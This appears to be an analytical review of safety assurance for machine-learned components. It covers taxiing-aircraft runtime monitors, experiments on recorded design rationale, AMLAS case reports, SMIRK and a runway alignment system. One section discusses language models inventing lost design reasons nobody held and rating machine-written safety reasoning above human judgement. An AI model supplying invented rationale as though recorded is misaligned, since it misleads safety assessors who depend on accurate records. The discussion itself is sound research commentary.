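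But under the overcast sky, the measure also wrongly reported a violation in 20 percent of cases where the aircraft was within its limit. Suppose the aircraft is over the limit 1 percent of the time. Out of 10,000 moments, the measure would correctly report 99 of the 100 violations and raise 1,980 false alarms, so about 95 percent of its alarms would be false. An operator would soon want a higher threshold, which could be the start of practical drift.

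The 30 percent threshold can also fail when the model has no information about the aircraft's position. Asaadi and colleagues chose a type of model that returns equal probabilities when its inputs differ from the data used to build it. Equal probabilities over nine bands put only 2/9, or 22 percent, outside the limit, so the threshold alone would let the aircraft continue. If the model instead spread its uncertainty evenly over the width of a 30-metre runway, the figure would be 26/30, or 87 percent, and the aircraft would stop. The separate detector for unfamiliar pictures must therefore be able to stop the aircraft on its own.

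The measure is better understood as the middle layer in Bloomfield and Rushby's nuclear example, which reduces the demands on something simpler. It is not the kind of guard they would rely on, because its decision trees are learned and use the same camera as the network, so fog on the lens would affect both.

### After the 2020 architecture

By 2023, Denney and colleagues were demonstrating the measure on harder cases, including a runway intersection with no centerline, obscured markings and shadows. For each case, they displayed the forecast of the aircraft's position, the alarm for unfamiliar pictures and the resulting action. They had also connected live signals to the safety argument, so that an item of evidence could weaken during a run. They distinguished these changes from revisions to the argument between runs, and warned that an argument that needed frequent revision was probably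 invalid to begin with.

In 2024, He and Schumann turned from stopping the network to replacing it. They analysed two taxiing networks in simulation. One had a small bias on one side of the centerline. The other did better there but made substantial errors far out on the opposite side. Each network steered the aircraft satisfactorily because the controller tolerated its errors, which supports testing the whole aircraft as well as the network. Conversely, Asaadi and colleagues point out that an aircraft can exceed its limit even when the network's estimates are accurate.

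He and Schumann's monitor checks rules about the aircraft's behaviour over time. If the active network stops meeting them, the monitor switches to another network that performs well in the current situation, or to a conventional fallback if there is none. Further rules prevent abrupt transitions and repeated switching. The monitor uses signals from the aircraft and its navigation system as well as the network, so it depends less on the camera than the 2020 measure does. But none of those signals gives the aircraft's true position, and the monitor chooses between networks using a map of their strengths built in simulation. If the map is wrong for a particular runway, the monitor may switch to a worse network.

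Other teams have built guarded taxiing systems. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* describes a demonstration of one that uses a neural network. Warwick, in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*, reports that Boeing demonstrated learned taxiing on a real Cessna Caravan at NASA's Ames Research Center. Real runs address the doubt about whether a simulator resembles a runway, but they accumulate slowly. Three hundred runs without an overrun would show, at 95 percent confidence, only that the aircraft leaves the runway less than once in 100 runs.

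## Controlled experiments on recorded reasons

If an operator wants the taxiing aircraft's network to stay engaged longer, and the engineers who chose the original setting have left, a record of their reasons should help whoever has to decide whether to change it. Researchers can test this by giving such a record to some people and not to others. Most of these experiments concern ordinary software design, and only a few safety arguments.

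### Changing a design after its designers have left

In 2000, Bratthall, Johansson and Regnell gave 17 people from industry and universities realistic change requests for two complex embedded systems. They compared people's work with and without a document explaining why each system was structured as it was. For one system, people with the document were significantly faster and more often correct. The results for the other were inconclusive, but with so few participants the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. The document was written after the systems were designed, so the experiment did not test reasons recorded while designers were making their decisions.

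Six years later, *Documenting Design Decision Rationale to Improve Individual and Team Design Decision Making* (Falessi, Cantone and Becker) tested 50 master's students in Rome. The students took over a fictional hospital software project whose requirements had changed and whose original designers were unavailable. Each student reconsidered two design decisions. For one, the file gave only the option the designers had chosen. For the other, the file also included scores for how important each objective was and how well each option met it. The students then met in teams of five to review their decisions.

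Students chose the correct option 86 percent of the time with the recorded reasons and 64 percent without them. Teams did so 67 and 11 percent of the time. Neither individuals nor teams took significantly more or less time. The published p-values are 0.025 for individuals and 0.022 for teams. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the reasons had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if it is below 0.05.)

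The team result is uncertain because it rests on only nine teams, after Falessi and colleagues excluded eight students and one team for rounding their times. The percentages correspond to six teams out of nine and one out of nine, and an exact test on those counts gives a p-value only just below 0.05. Each team decision also combined five individual ones. If all five had to be right, an individual success rate of 64 percent would give a team rate of 0.64⁵, or about 11 percent. Much of the gap in team success rates may therefore come from compounding the gap in individual rates.

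A bigger weakness is that Falessi and colleagues defined the "correct" option as the one most participants chose. If the recorded scores steered participants towards an option, they also helped to make that option count as correct. The researchers reply that, in their judgement, the most popular option was also the most useful one for every decision. That helps, but they had developed the documentation method they were testing.

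Writing the reasons for one decision took 17 minutes on average, and updating them after a change took three. Based on the researchers' figures, each additional correct decision would require about 80 minutes of writing if someone used each record only once, which is little time if the decision affects whether an aircraft leaves the runway.

### A method tested on experienced architects

To avoid interrupting designers, de Jong, van Steenbergen and colleagues (2017), in *Reasoning on Architecture Design*, developed the Rationale Capture Cycle, a one-page diagram that is meant to produce the record as a by-product of designing. It takes the designer through these steps:

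1. State the problem.
2. List the options.
3. Describe the benefits and weaknesses of each option.
4. Identify assumptions and constraints.
5. Explain the trade-offs.
6. Look for risks, then decide.

Designers are supposed to re-examine their earlier answers throughout. For the taxiing aircraft's stopping threshold, the options might be a 20, 30 or 40 percent probability of being over the limit. The trade-off would be between overruns and needless stops. One assumption would be that the calculated probability is accurate.

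Ten architects working for the Dutch IT company Sogeti, with 13 to 38 years of experience, had about two hours to design a system for a fictional bank. Five had the diagram. The researchers matched the two groups for experience, age and skill instead of assigning people at random. Each architect then judged three anonymous designs by other participants and divided 100 points among them.

| Measure | With the diagram | Without it | p-value |
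|---|---|---|---|
| Total points from other architects | 590 | 410 | 0.055 |
| Wins in paired comparisons | 19 | 11 | 0.069 |
| Recorded elements of rationale | 122 | 69 | 0.072 |
| Average minutes spent | 130 | 107 | 0.138 |

The group with the diagram did better on quality and took longer, but none of the differences is statistically significant in the 2017 report's tests. One of the group's five members did not use the diagram, and two others wrote 74 of the 122 elements. *Evaluating Design Rationale in Architecture* (De Jong, Van Der Werf and colleagues, 2019) nevertheless states that the group using the method "outperforms the control group", which is true of the totals but could be due to chance.

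The 2019 paper also reports a strong correlation between better rationale and higher quality. In the 2017 figures, the correlation between the number of recorded elements and the points a design received is about 0.91. But the judges read the documentation together with the design, so a fuller explanation may have earned points even if it did not improve the design. Good architects may also explain more. The first possibility would be dangerous in a safety review, because an assessor might approve an unsafe system because it was well explained.

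A second session came closer to the situation of the engineers who inherit the taxiing aircraft. Eight architects modified designs from the first session, and four of them received the original reasons. Those four earned 421 points, against 379 for the other group. They also took 89 minutes on average instead of 110, but this difference came mostly from two slow people in the other group. De Jong and colleagues consider it unproven that having the reasons had an effect. Both groups could also use the diagram, which may have reduced any difference.

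### Which reasons help, and whom

Falessi and others later ran two experiments, with 75 master's students in total, to find out which parts of a design record are worth writing. The value of an item depended on its type, such as an assumption or a related requirement, and on the task. Keeping only the items that people needed at least half the time would have roughly halved the record's length.

This rule could be dangerous for safety records. Engineers might rarely need the assumption that the airport's visibility reading matches what the wing camera can see, but when fog is patchy it could be the most important line in the file. Records can also leave out too much. De Jong and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Karsenty in which a design record lacked answers to half the questions people had about the reasons for a design.

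Experience seems to affect how much recorded reasons help, though its effect is hard to predict. *Do architectural design decisions improve the understanding of software architecture?* (2014) reports two experiments in which some participants received recorded design decisions and the reasons for them. The records significantly improved understanding in one experiment and in the two combined, without affecting the time participants needed. More experienced participants gained more, plausibly because they knew how to use the reasons.

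Novices may need more structure. In *Two Controlled Experiments on Model-based Architectural Decision Making*, Lytra, Gaubatz and Zdun (2015) gave software architecture students reusable decision models, which are ready-made guides to recurring design choices. The students worked significantly faster and more effectively with them. A safety team could similarly reuse an argument about emergency braking from an earlier aircraft, but would have to check that the reasons still applied. An experiment that rewards speed may not show whether people make that check.

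### Notation and the arguments people build

The software experiments mostly gave people finished reasons to use, whereas people writing a safety case have to produce them. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a safety case free of confirmation bias. It then describes an experiment on whether the notation people use affects the structure of their argument.

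Structure could matter because eliminative argumentation, unlike GSN, starts from doubts. However, structure is only an indirect measure of quality, since two groups could draw very different diagrams of the perception failover and both overlook worn runway markings. To find out whether a notation reduces bias, researchers would also have to count the known flaws each group found.

In practice, companies may choose a notation to suit the reader. BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes presenting one argument both in GSN, because external auditors expected it, and as a Bayesian network, to convince the company's own safety engineers. The company later added eliminative argumentation to its GSN diagrams. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) expresses doubt that practice needs new notations. According to the paper, teams that treat a safety case as paperwork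 tend to write it after the fact, which leaves it open to confirmation bias. If so, when a safety case is written may matter more than its notation, and an experiment would have to vary both to find out.

Experiments on reading risk information don't favour one format either. In earlier tests with master's students, tables were easier to understand than diagrams made of icons. *An Empirical Study on the Comprehensibility of Graphical Security Risk Models* (Volden-Freberg and Erdogan, 2019) found that people understood graphical and textual risk notes equally well, but spent 23 percent less time per task with the graphical ones. In a pilot experiment, De La Vara, Marin and colleagues (2016) compared the text of safety standards with diagrams and got mixed results.

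All these tests measure whether readers understand what is on the page. A safety assessor must also notice what is missing, such as a third way the failover could fail, and an easier-to-read format may not help with that.

### Doubts written by a language model

Language models can now draft safety arguments, propose defeaters and review the result. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) analysed 172 defeaters that GPT-4 had written in an earlier study by Viger and colleagues for two industrial assurance cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Two reviewers had scored how well each defeater explained three things: what was wrong, where in the argument, and why it mattered. Each part scored 0 if it was missing or unsuitable, 1 if it was generic, and 2 if it was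 specific and reasonable.

For the "why" part, one reviewer gave the top score to 120 of the 172 defeaters and the other to 119. On those totals, about 70 percent of the machine's reasons were good. But the reviewers often meant different defeaters, and they gave the same score in only 103 cases, or 60 percent. Since both gave the top score so often, they would have agreed on many defeaters by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

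κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The reviewers agreed on 56 percent of the cruise control reasons and would have agreed on 57 percent by chance, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is about −0.02. Across all parts and both systems, kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement. If two reviewers can't agree on which reasons are good, the percentage judged good depends heavily on the reviewer.

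Rohlinger and colleagues propose an automatic rater as a remedy. They trained it mainly on defeaters on which the reviewers agreed and tested it on disputed ones, where it achieved an average F1 score of 0.84 (a measure of classification accuracy from 0 to 1). However, their figures suggest that a rating counted as correct if it matched either reviewer. If one reviewer said "generic" and the other "reasonable", almost any rating would then count as correct. The published counts imply that a program giving the top score to every reason in the cruise control test would have matched at least one reviewer in 40 of 42 cases. The rater scored only 0.43 and 0.49 on those reasons when compared with each reviewer separately. It gives more consistent ratings, but the test doesn't show that they are better.

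*ARGOS* (2026), a paper on deriving safety requirements for robots, shows that language models can rate machine-written safety reasoning more highly than people do. Three people with technical backgrounds in safety-critical systems rated 108 machine-written hazard scenarios without knowing which method had produced them. Language models rating the same kind of work gave scores about 1.5 points higher. For a robot delivering hot water, one method repeated variations of the risk of slipping six times, which the human reviewers called "Correct Nonsense". The paper's own method found a conflict between protective measures, in which an emergency stop creates a hazard from the liquid.

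In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had four models review whole assurance cases, using prompts based on established review criteria. They measured how coherent, useful and informative the reviews were, and found DeepSeek-R1 the best. Some comments were invented or too generic to be useful, so the researchers recommend keeping human reviewers. A more direct test would be to insert known flaws into the arguments and count how many each model finds.

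GPT-4 and the four models that Yu and colleagues tested are much weaker than the models available at the end of 2026, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models. Deciding which reasons are good is still a problem with better models, and it may be harder because their weaker reasons will also sound convincing.

Another problem is that a language model could replace a lost reason with one that nobody held. If a project has lost its reason for running failover tests on wet runways at dusk, a model could plausibly suggest that the team wanted the hardest conditions, even if the team actually chose dusk because the runway was free. An invented reason is worse than a gap in the file, because a gap at least prompts someone to ask.

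Tang, Bex and colleagues (2018) warn in *Improving Software Design Reasoning* that human designers, too, can write a rationale afterwards to fit a decision they made intuitively. A language model makes this easier and can do it for every decision in a project. The defeater card that Gohar and colleagues propose has separate entries for automated and human contributors. Engineers could label every recorded reason in the same way and add whether anyone relied on it when making the decision. A reason that a model generates later can still be useful, provided engineers record it as a hypothesis to check.

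### From software design to safety judgements

The experiments give moderate support to the narrow claim that a good record of the original designers' reasons helps people choose a better design when requirements change and those designers are gone. Falessi and colleagues provide the strongest evidence, and the mixed results of the smaller experiments are compatible with it. An engineer who inherits the taxiing aircraft and must reconsider its failover timing faces a similar task.

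Deciding whether the aircraft is safe enough differs from the task given to the students in Rome, who chose between listed options, one of which was always correct. A safety assessor must judge whether a claim is true, and the right answer may be that the evidence is insufficient to decide. Also, researchers with no stake in the decision wrote the experimental records to help the reader, whereas the author of a safety case usually has a stake. A one-sided record could make assessors more confident and less accurate, but the software experiments did not test for this.

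Most of the students in Rome had little professional experience. Experienced assessors might gain less from a record because they can work out many reasons themselves, or they might gain more, as in the 2014 experiments. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes research in which psychologists evaluated arguments better than students did, especially in recognizing the warrant that links evidence to a claim. Participants were told to check for internal consistency and logical fallacies, and the psychologists did so a little over 40 percent of the time, compared with about 12 percent for the students. Results from students may therefore underestimate how well professionals review arguments, although the professionals also often skipped the check.

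In research on risk notation, experiments with students favoured tables. Labunets, Massacci and Tedeschi then tested 61 professionals with an average of nine years' experience. Research on safety arguments also needs experiments with professionals, using a task that has a known answer.

### An experiment that would close the gap

The participants should be practising safety assessors, and they should approve or refuse proposed changes to the taxiing aircraft. One change might extend its use to clear days at 11:45, when one network did badly in the simulator. Another might harmlessly reorder two checks.

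Engineers would establish the correct answers beforehand by simulating the aircraft with each change, so the experiment would not depend on the most popular answer being right. If an excessive offset normally occurs in 0.4 percent of runs, 10,000 runs would produce about 40. A change that tripled the rate would produce about 120, far more than chance could explain. At three minutes per run, a hundred simulators could test one change in five hours.

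Every assessor would receive the same test results and hazard log for a given change, with one of three additions:

- further technical description, to control for the amount of reading
- reasons that the engineers recorded while they were designing the system
- reasons that a current language model wrote afterwards from the evidence alone

Some of the engineers' reasons should be wrong, because real records contain errors and a useful record must not lead assessors to accept those errors. The assessors should not know who wrote the reasons. Each assessor would judge six changes, a safe one and an unsafe one with each of the three kinds of file, and the researchers would rotate which changes go with which kind of file. A random half of the assessors would also have to write down and investigate the strongest objections before deciding. Each assessor should work under the same instructions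 for all six changes, because someone told to investigate objections in one case can't forget that instruction in the next.

The main outcomes would be the share of unsafe changes that assessors approve and the share of safe changes they refuse. Researchers need both measures, since a record that made assessors refuse everything would score perfectly on the first. They should also measure how confident the assessors are and how long the engineers spend writing.

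The number of assessors depends on the size of the effect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in wrong approvals from p₁ to p₂, at the usual 0.05 level, the researchers need roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

judgements of unsafe changes with each kind of file. Each assessor supplies one, so n is also the number of assessors. If recorded reasons reduced errors as much as they did for the students in Rome, from 36 to 14 percent, about 60 assessors would be enough. A fall from 30 to 20 percent would still be valuable, but detecting it would take about 290, which would probably require several aviation authorities to cooperate.

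The same experiment could measure how often a language model invents reasons. The researchers would compare its explanations with the ones the engineers had recorded at the time, and count how many differences the assessors noticed.

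## Case reports on safety cases for learned components

Experiments on recorded reasons use tasks that people can finish in a few hours, but a complete safety case for a learned component can take a team years. Case reports show which reasons a team managed to write down, what evidence it found and where it had to make assumptions.

### AMLAS, from hazard to deployment

Many of these teams follow AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set it out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* as 17 activities in six stages. Each stage ends with an argument pattern, a GSN diagram with blanks that engineers fill in for their own system. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) revise the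 method to 18 activities and apply it to a car that must recognise stop signs.

*Scoping* connects the component to a hazard, in this case a car that drives through a stop sign. The engineers decide how many missed signs are acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver, and how many camera frames the car needs to recognise a sign in time to brake. Paterson and colleagues require the component to detect a stop sign on the planned path in 95 percent of frames within 80 metres. They limit false detections to under 1 percent of frames, because a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind, and require the estimated position to be within 1.2 metres of the true one. The engineers record how these figures follow from the hazard, with the safety analysis of the whole car as evidence. AMLAS relies on this analysis having identified the right requirements, so it would not reveal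 a hazard that the engineers of the taxiing aircraft had overlooked.

In the *safety requirements* stage, engineers turn these demands into quantities that developers can measure, and record why meeting the target is enough. Expert reviews or simulations provide the evidence. The example sets a minimum of 0.90 for average precision, a score that reflects how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are correct and how well it places them. The detector must reach that score in specified amounts of rain, fog, glare and damage to the sign. But a detector that makes no false detections and misses 10 percent of the signs, twice what the safety requirement allows, would score 0.90. Paterson and colleagues tell engineers to check the target against all three safety requirements, but do not carry out the check in their example. Without this check, a network could pass every later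 test and still miss too many stop signs.

In *data management*, engineers record why the training pictures are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough for a network to learn the task. They check samples and statistics to support this. In the example, the pictures come from Germany, so the engineers remove signs that British roads don't have. They also add synthetic pictures of heavy rain, which can hide a stop sign, because the real set has too few. They keep separate sets for development, the developers' own tests and final verification.

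During *model learning*, the developers log why they chose the type of network, its settings and one version from the many they trained, with their own tests as evidence. The choice affects the hazards directly, because one version may miss fewer signs while another makes fewer needless stops.

*Model verification* tests the detector on images not used in development, including deliberately difficult ones such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. The testers must be independent of the developers. They record why the tests are demanding enough and why the test computer is a fair substitute for the one in the car. Most of the evidence is test results, though mathematical proof is possible for some smaller networks. In an illustrative graph, the detector's score falls below 0.90 once fog passes 0.5 on the graph's scale. The engineers would then have to show that fog in service stays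 below that level, because in thicker fog the car could again miss a stop sign.

*Model deployment* has changed most since 2021. Under the original guidance, engineers integrated the network, tested it in the whole system and kept a log of the errors they expected from it. In the 2025 version, they first list their assumptions about the hardware, software and surroundings, then check the real platform against the list. In the example, the car's computer stores the network's weights at lower precision than the developers' computers did, so the engineers repeat the verification tests on it. They must also argue that broken assumptions will be detected and managed throughout the system's life. Paterson and colleagues cite Denney and Pai's work on the taxiing aircraft as an example of such monitoring. The new list of documents no longer includes a log of expected errors, which is a loss because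 the designers of the surrounding system need to know which errors to guard against.

### An emergency brake in a simulator

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes what the team believes was the first complete use of AMLAS by people other than its inventors. A Swedish research institute and several companies spent two years on SMIRK, an emergency braking system designed to avoid hitting pedestrians on country roads. They published the code, the safety case and 185 gigabytes of data. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and the team warns against ever using it in a real vehicle.

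SMIRK works as follows:

1. A radar detects an object, and software calculates the time to a collision.
2. If that time is under four seconds, a neural network checks the latest camera picture for a pedestrian.
3. If the network finds one, an anomaly detector compares that part of the picture with the training data.
4. Simple rules exclude impossible cases, such as a pedestrian flying through the air.
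5. If the combined confidence is high enough, SMIRK brakes as hard as it can.

The team limited the operational design domain to a rural road in clear daylight, with a speed of at most 70 kilometres per hour, no other traffic and no more than one pedestrian. It identified two hazards. SMIRK could miss a pedestrian, although the driver could still brake. SMIRK could also brake for something that isn't a pedestrian, which the team calls *ghost braking*, and the driver could not counteract this.

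The records for ghost braking run from the hazard to a claim like this:

| Step | What the safety case records |
|---|---|
| Hazard | SMIRK brakes when no collision with a pedestrian is imminent |
| Safety requirement | Reject input that does not resemble the training data |
| Measurable target | False positives in at most 0.1 percent of images within 80 metres |
| Data specification | Include pedestrians and also other objects of types that may appear on the road |
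| Test result | 330 false positives in 158,066 images (0.21 percent) without the anomaly detector; 23 (0.015 percent) with it |
| Claim | Tests on data kept out of development show that the component meets its safety requirements |

An outsider can follow every step and see that the network fails its target without the anomaly detector. The argument also contains a narrower claim about ghost braking, but the evidence cited for it is the anomaly detector's design, which shows how the team meant to control the hazard. The figures on how well this worked appear under the general claim in another diagram, so a reviewer has to connect them to the narrower claim.

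### Reading SMIRK's percentages

The false-positive percentage depends on the mix of pictures. Each scenario contains a single pedestrian or a single geometric shape, so SMIRK can mistake a shape for a person only in pictures without a pedestrian, which made up about 5,900 of the 158,066. Roughly half of the 330 false positives were pyramids, and the rest were children whom the network had found but outlined badly. The network mistook a pyramid for a person in nearly 3 percent of the pictures where such a mistake was possible. A limit of 0.1 percent of all pictures is less strict than it sounds, because it would have allowed about 158 false positives, almost as many as the pyramids caused.

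With the anomaly detector switched on, no shape got through. That is encouraging, but the thousands of pictures came from only 40 scenarios in which a cube or a pyramid crossed the road. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of what the car might meet, 40 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of about 7 percent. They are far from a random sample, since real roads have deer, rubbish bins and shadows. Borg and colleagues likewise conclude that the examples of non-pedestrians have very little variety, because nothing appears in a simulator unless someone puts it there.

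The anomaly detector also rejected real pedestrians. Within 50 metres, the number of pictures with a missed pedestrian rose from 165 to 2,927 out of 92,592, or from 0.18 to 3.2 percent. This still passed because the limit was 7 percent. Within 80 metres, SMIRK lost nine correct detections for every false positive that the anomaly detector removed.

Another requirement is that in 99 percent of five-picture sequences, SMIRK misses a pedestrian at most once. With the anomaly detector, it missed more than once in 2.3 percent of sequences, above the 1 percent allowed. The results table compares this figure with a limit of 3 percent and counts it as a pass, but it fails the requirement as written. The detector, which was meant to prevent ghost braking, therefore made SMIRK break a requirement about missed pedestrians. Readers can discover this only because the team published both the requirement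 and the result.

The errors may be more serious than they look from the percentages, because SMIRK never reconsiders an object that the anomaly detector has rejected, so a wrong rejection in one picture lasts for the whole encounter. The tests of the complete system didn't show this problem. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 basic scenarios with a pedestrian, but it still hit the pedestrian in two. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran toward a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and braking hardly slowed the car before the collision. Both counted as successes because the requirement was to start braking, not to avoid a collision.

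The team recorded many of its design choices well. For example, the anomaly detector was unreliable at close range, so they compared its errors at four distances and decided to use it only beyond 10 metres. They also describe three ways of cropping the part of the image to be checked, and why they kept one of them. An engineer who moves SMIRK to city streets, where pedestrians are often close, would know to revisit the 10-metre decision.

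The reasons for the safety limits are much weaker. The required detection accuracy of 93 percent comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance, and other limits come from earlier research on pedestrian detection. Borg and colleagues checked that SMIRK could meet the 93 percent requirement, but they did not derive it from an acceptable number of deaths or injuries, so the safety case has no equivalent of the target level of safety for the taxiing aircraft.

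### Other uses of AMLAS

SMIRK's network has about 7.5 million parameters and was already a modest design in 2022, so its error rates are weak evidence of how current detectors perform. The way its team connected hazards, data and tests remains more relevant, and researchers have since applied AMLAS to quite different systems.

Paterson and colleagues describe its use for automatic wildfire alerts, where the two main hazards are a missed fire and a false alarm. They also describe AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure for patients with sepsis. Scoping and safety requirements were the hardest stages for AI Clinician because doctors, developers and safety engineers had to work out together which treatments counted as unsafe, whereas a stop sign is either present or absent.

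The most interesting case is a decision aid for diagnosing prostate cancer, because it is in clinical use. Once it was in service, its team found that the system can correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, a hazard they had not identified during design. They then re-evaluated their original hazard analysis. This is better evidence for AMLAS than a complete set of documents, because it shows people using the record to respond to something they had missed. It doesn't show whether a team without AMLAS would have responded differently.

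### Keeping a landing aircraft on the centerline

The most recent aviation report, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), concerns a case similar to that of the taxiing aircraft. An aircraft that has just touched down must align its nose with the centre of the runway as it slows. The authors work for GE companies. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored the report, published in July 2026, but does not treat it as policy.

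The system is hypothetical. Paul and colleagues chose it from four candidates by a weighted score, in which the complexity of the AI and the ease of publishing each had a weight of 9 and the maturity of existing verification evidence had a weight of 0. This weighting suits a study of how to construct an argument, but readers should not expect the study to contain much evidence.

The aircraft has three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing. Each camera feeds its own perception subsystem, which consists of a filter for abnormal pictures and a neural network. The network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centerline and its heading error, as TaxiNet does. A flight management system compares the three sets of estimates and sends commands to the autopilot. Paul and colleagues assume development assurance level A, the most demanding, because losing steering control during landing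 could be catastrophic. They consider aircraft with and without a person who can override the autopilot.

The network itself is small and comes from earlier research. Its developers reduced each picture to a grid of 8 by 16 pixels and trained several versions on simulated pictures from a taxiing Cessna. The table gives the average squared error, with the position and heading errors added together:

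| Training pictures | Tested in the morning | Tested in the afternoon | Tested under overcast | Tested at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning only | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Night only | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four conditions | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

Training on all four conditions clearly helps, and even gives better results at night than training on night pictures alone. But the error at night is still almost six times the error under an overcast sky. How dangerous that is depends on how much of the error is in position and how much is in heading, which the combined score doesn't separate. If all of the 15.7 error came from position, the network would typically be about 4 metres off, but if it all came from heading, the position estimates could be perfect. The score can't show whether the aircraft would stay within a limit such as 2 metres.

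All the pictures show the view from the right wing. The report has no data or test results for the other two cameras. The pictures also come from a dataset made for taxiing, so someone would have to argue that they represent an aircraft that has just landed and is moving much faster.

Paul and colleagues trace failure conditions through three levels. The whole system can lose its steering or steer wrongly. The perception subsystems can stop supplying corrections or supply hazardously misleading ones. Inside a subsystem, the network can misread a picture because of ordinary disturbances such as noise or tilt. It can also produce nothing because the pictures have changed, for instance after someone recalibrates a camera, and the filter rejects them. The authors rate every failure condition at the upper two levels as catastrophic and state that the list is incomplete.

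They also count a wrong estimate from a normal picture as a failure condition, even if the network is working exactly as trained.

### Intent, Correctness and Innocuity

The argument for this system uses the *Overarching Properties*, which the FAA and NASA are considering as a basis for approving software that existing certification rules don't fit. A product must have three properties. *Intent* means that the defined behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the desired behaviour. *Correctness* means that the product behaves as defined under foreseeable operating conditions. *Innocuity* means that any part of the product not required by the defined behaviour has no unacceptable impact.

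Innocuity is the difficult one because engineers can't trace the parts of a neural network to requirements. Paul and colleagues look at the component's behaviour instead. Engineers identify every way the component could contribute to an unacceptable outcome. For each one, they write a requirement that controls it, either for the component or for the system that receives its output. If the list is complete and the requirements work, engineers don't need to know which part of the network would have caused the harm.

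The whole argument then depends on its premises, and Paul and colleagues leave it to the engineers of a real product to find evidence for them. For the runway system, all of the following are still assumptions:

| Property | Main premises | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The requirements are correct, complete and verifiable; the training data suit the operating conditions; nobody uses the component outside its intended scope | An efficient way to test whether data represent complex conditions; a definition of "abnormal" for the input filter |
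| Correctness | The training process and the test data are adequate; both the trained network and the version installed on the aircraft meet the requirements | Test results judged against a required accuracy |
| Innocuity | The safety assessment finds every failure condition; a requirement controls each one | A complete list of failure conditions; failure probabilities for the networks |

The argument also assumes that the pictures go through the same processing in training, testing and flight. Other engineers must verify this and the flight management system's response to bad estimates, usually under existing standards. That division of work is reasonable, but it leaves some of the hardest questions out of the argument about the network.

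The example requirements show how much work it takes to make the premises true. The main one is that the perception subsystem "shall compute the angle between the aircraft centerline and the runway centerline". It omits the distance from the centerline, which the network must also estimate, and doesn't specify how accurate the angle must be, so a subsystem that was wrong by 20 degrees would still meet it. As written, the requirement is incomplete, so the premise for Intent is false. Paul and colleagues offer their requirements as illustrations, and a real project would need far more of them.

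To catch wrong position estimates, the flight management system is required to announce a failure when all three subsystems disagree for ten cycles in a row. This condition is presumably not met if two subsystems agree on the same wrong position, which could easily happen at night if all three networks learned from similar pictures. Announcing a failure also does not bring the aircraft back to the centerline if there is no pilot to take over.

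### Cars that take instructions

AMLAS and the runway study deal with networks that estimate or recognise something. Newer driving systems use *vision-language-action models*, which take camera images and instructions in ordinary language and produce driving actions, often with an explanation in words. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, point out that an instruction can create a hazard. For example, an instruction to reverse may be harmless on an empty road but fatal when a pedestrian is behind the car.

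The RAISE method starts with the car industry's usual hazard analysis and adds "safe events", the expected results of following safe instructions. Engineers use one argument pattern to argue that the car rejects dangerous instructions and another to argue that it accepts suitable ones. They divide both claims by situation, such as crossing an intersection, overtaking or reversing, and then look for evidence for each. A taxiing aircraft that obeyed spoken instructions from the control tower would need a similar argument, because "turn left" is safe at one junction and dangerous at another.

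Yu and colleagues apply the patterns to SimLingo, an existing research system that drives in the CARLA simulator. The division by situation is useful because a reviewer has to consider what "dangerous" means in each one. The evidence is much less developed. Yu and colleagues do not discuss how often SimLingo rejected dangerous instructions or followed safe ones. Their procedure requires engineers to find suitable evidence for every lowest-level claim but has no explicit step for evidence that contradicts the claim, which invites confirmation bias.

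Yu and colleagues say that SimLingo should accept safe instructions so that it reaches its destination without collecting too many penalty points. This reason also reflects the simulator, where the goal is to score well on a driving benchmark. On a real road, a better reason would be that a car that ignores "stop" can injure someone. The researchers plan to cover ambiguous and deliberately misleading instructions in later work, and both seem essential before anyone uses the patterns for a real car.

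They also mention the BIG Argument, a general structure for AI safety cases proposed by Ibrahim Habli and others in 2025. Such a structure can help a team notice subjects it has left out, but the team still has to find the evidence for its own system.

### Comparing the reports

| System | Most explicit reasoning | Thinnest evidence | Who reviewed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIRK | Design choices, with rejected alternatives | Objects other than pedestrians; reasons for the safety limits | People from the organisations that built it, testers from a project partner, and journal reviewers |
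| Runway alignment | Which failures the network must control and which the rest of the aircraft must | Two of the three cameras; accuracy in metres and degrees | No independent assessor named |
| SimLingo | Which situations make an instruction dangerous | How often the car responds correctly | No independent assessor named |

SMIRK had the most thorough review. Reviewers inspected the requirements and the data specification individually, met to compare their findings and later checked the corrections. The engineers who led the final tests of the network had not helped develop it, but they belonged to the same project, and three of the paper's authors decided whether the whole system had passed its last tests. No regulator or outside safety assessor had to decide whether to accept the risk.

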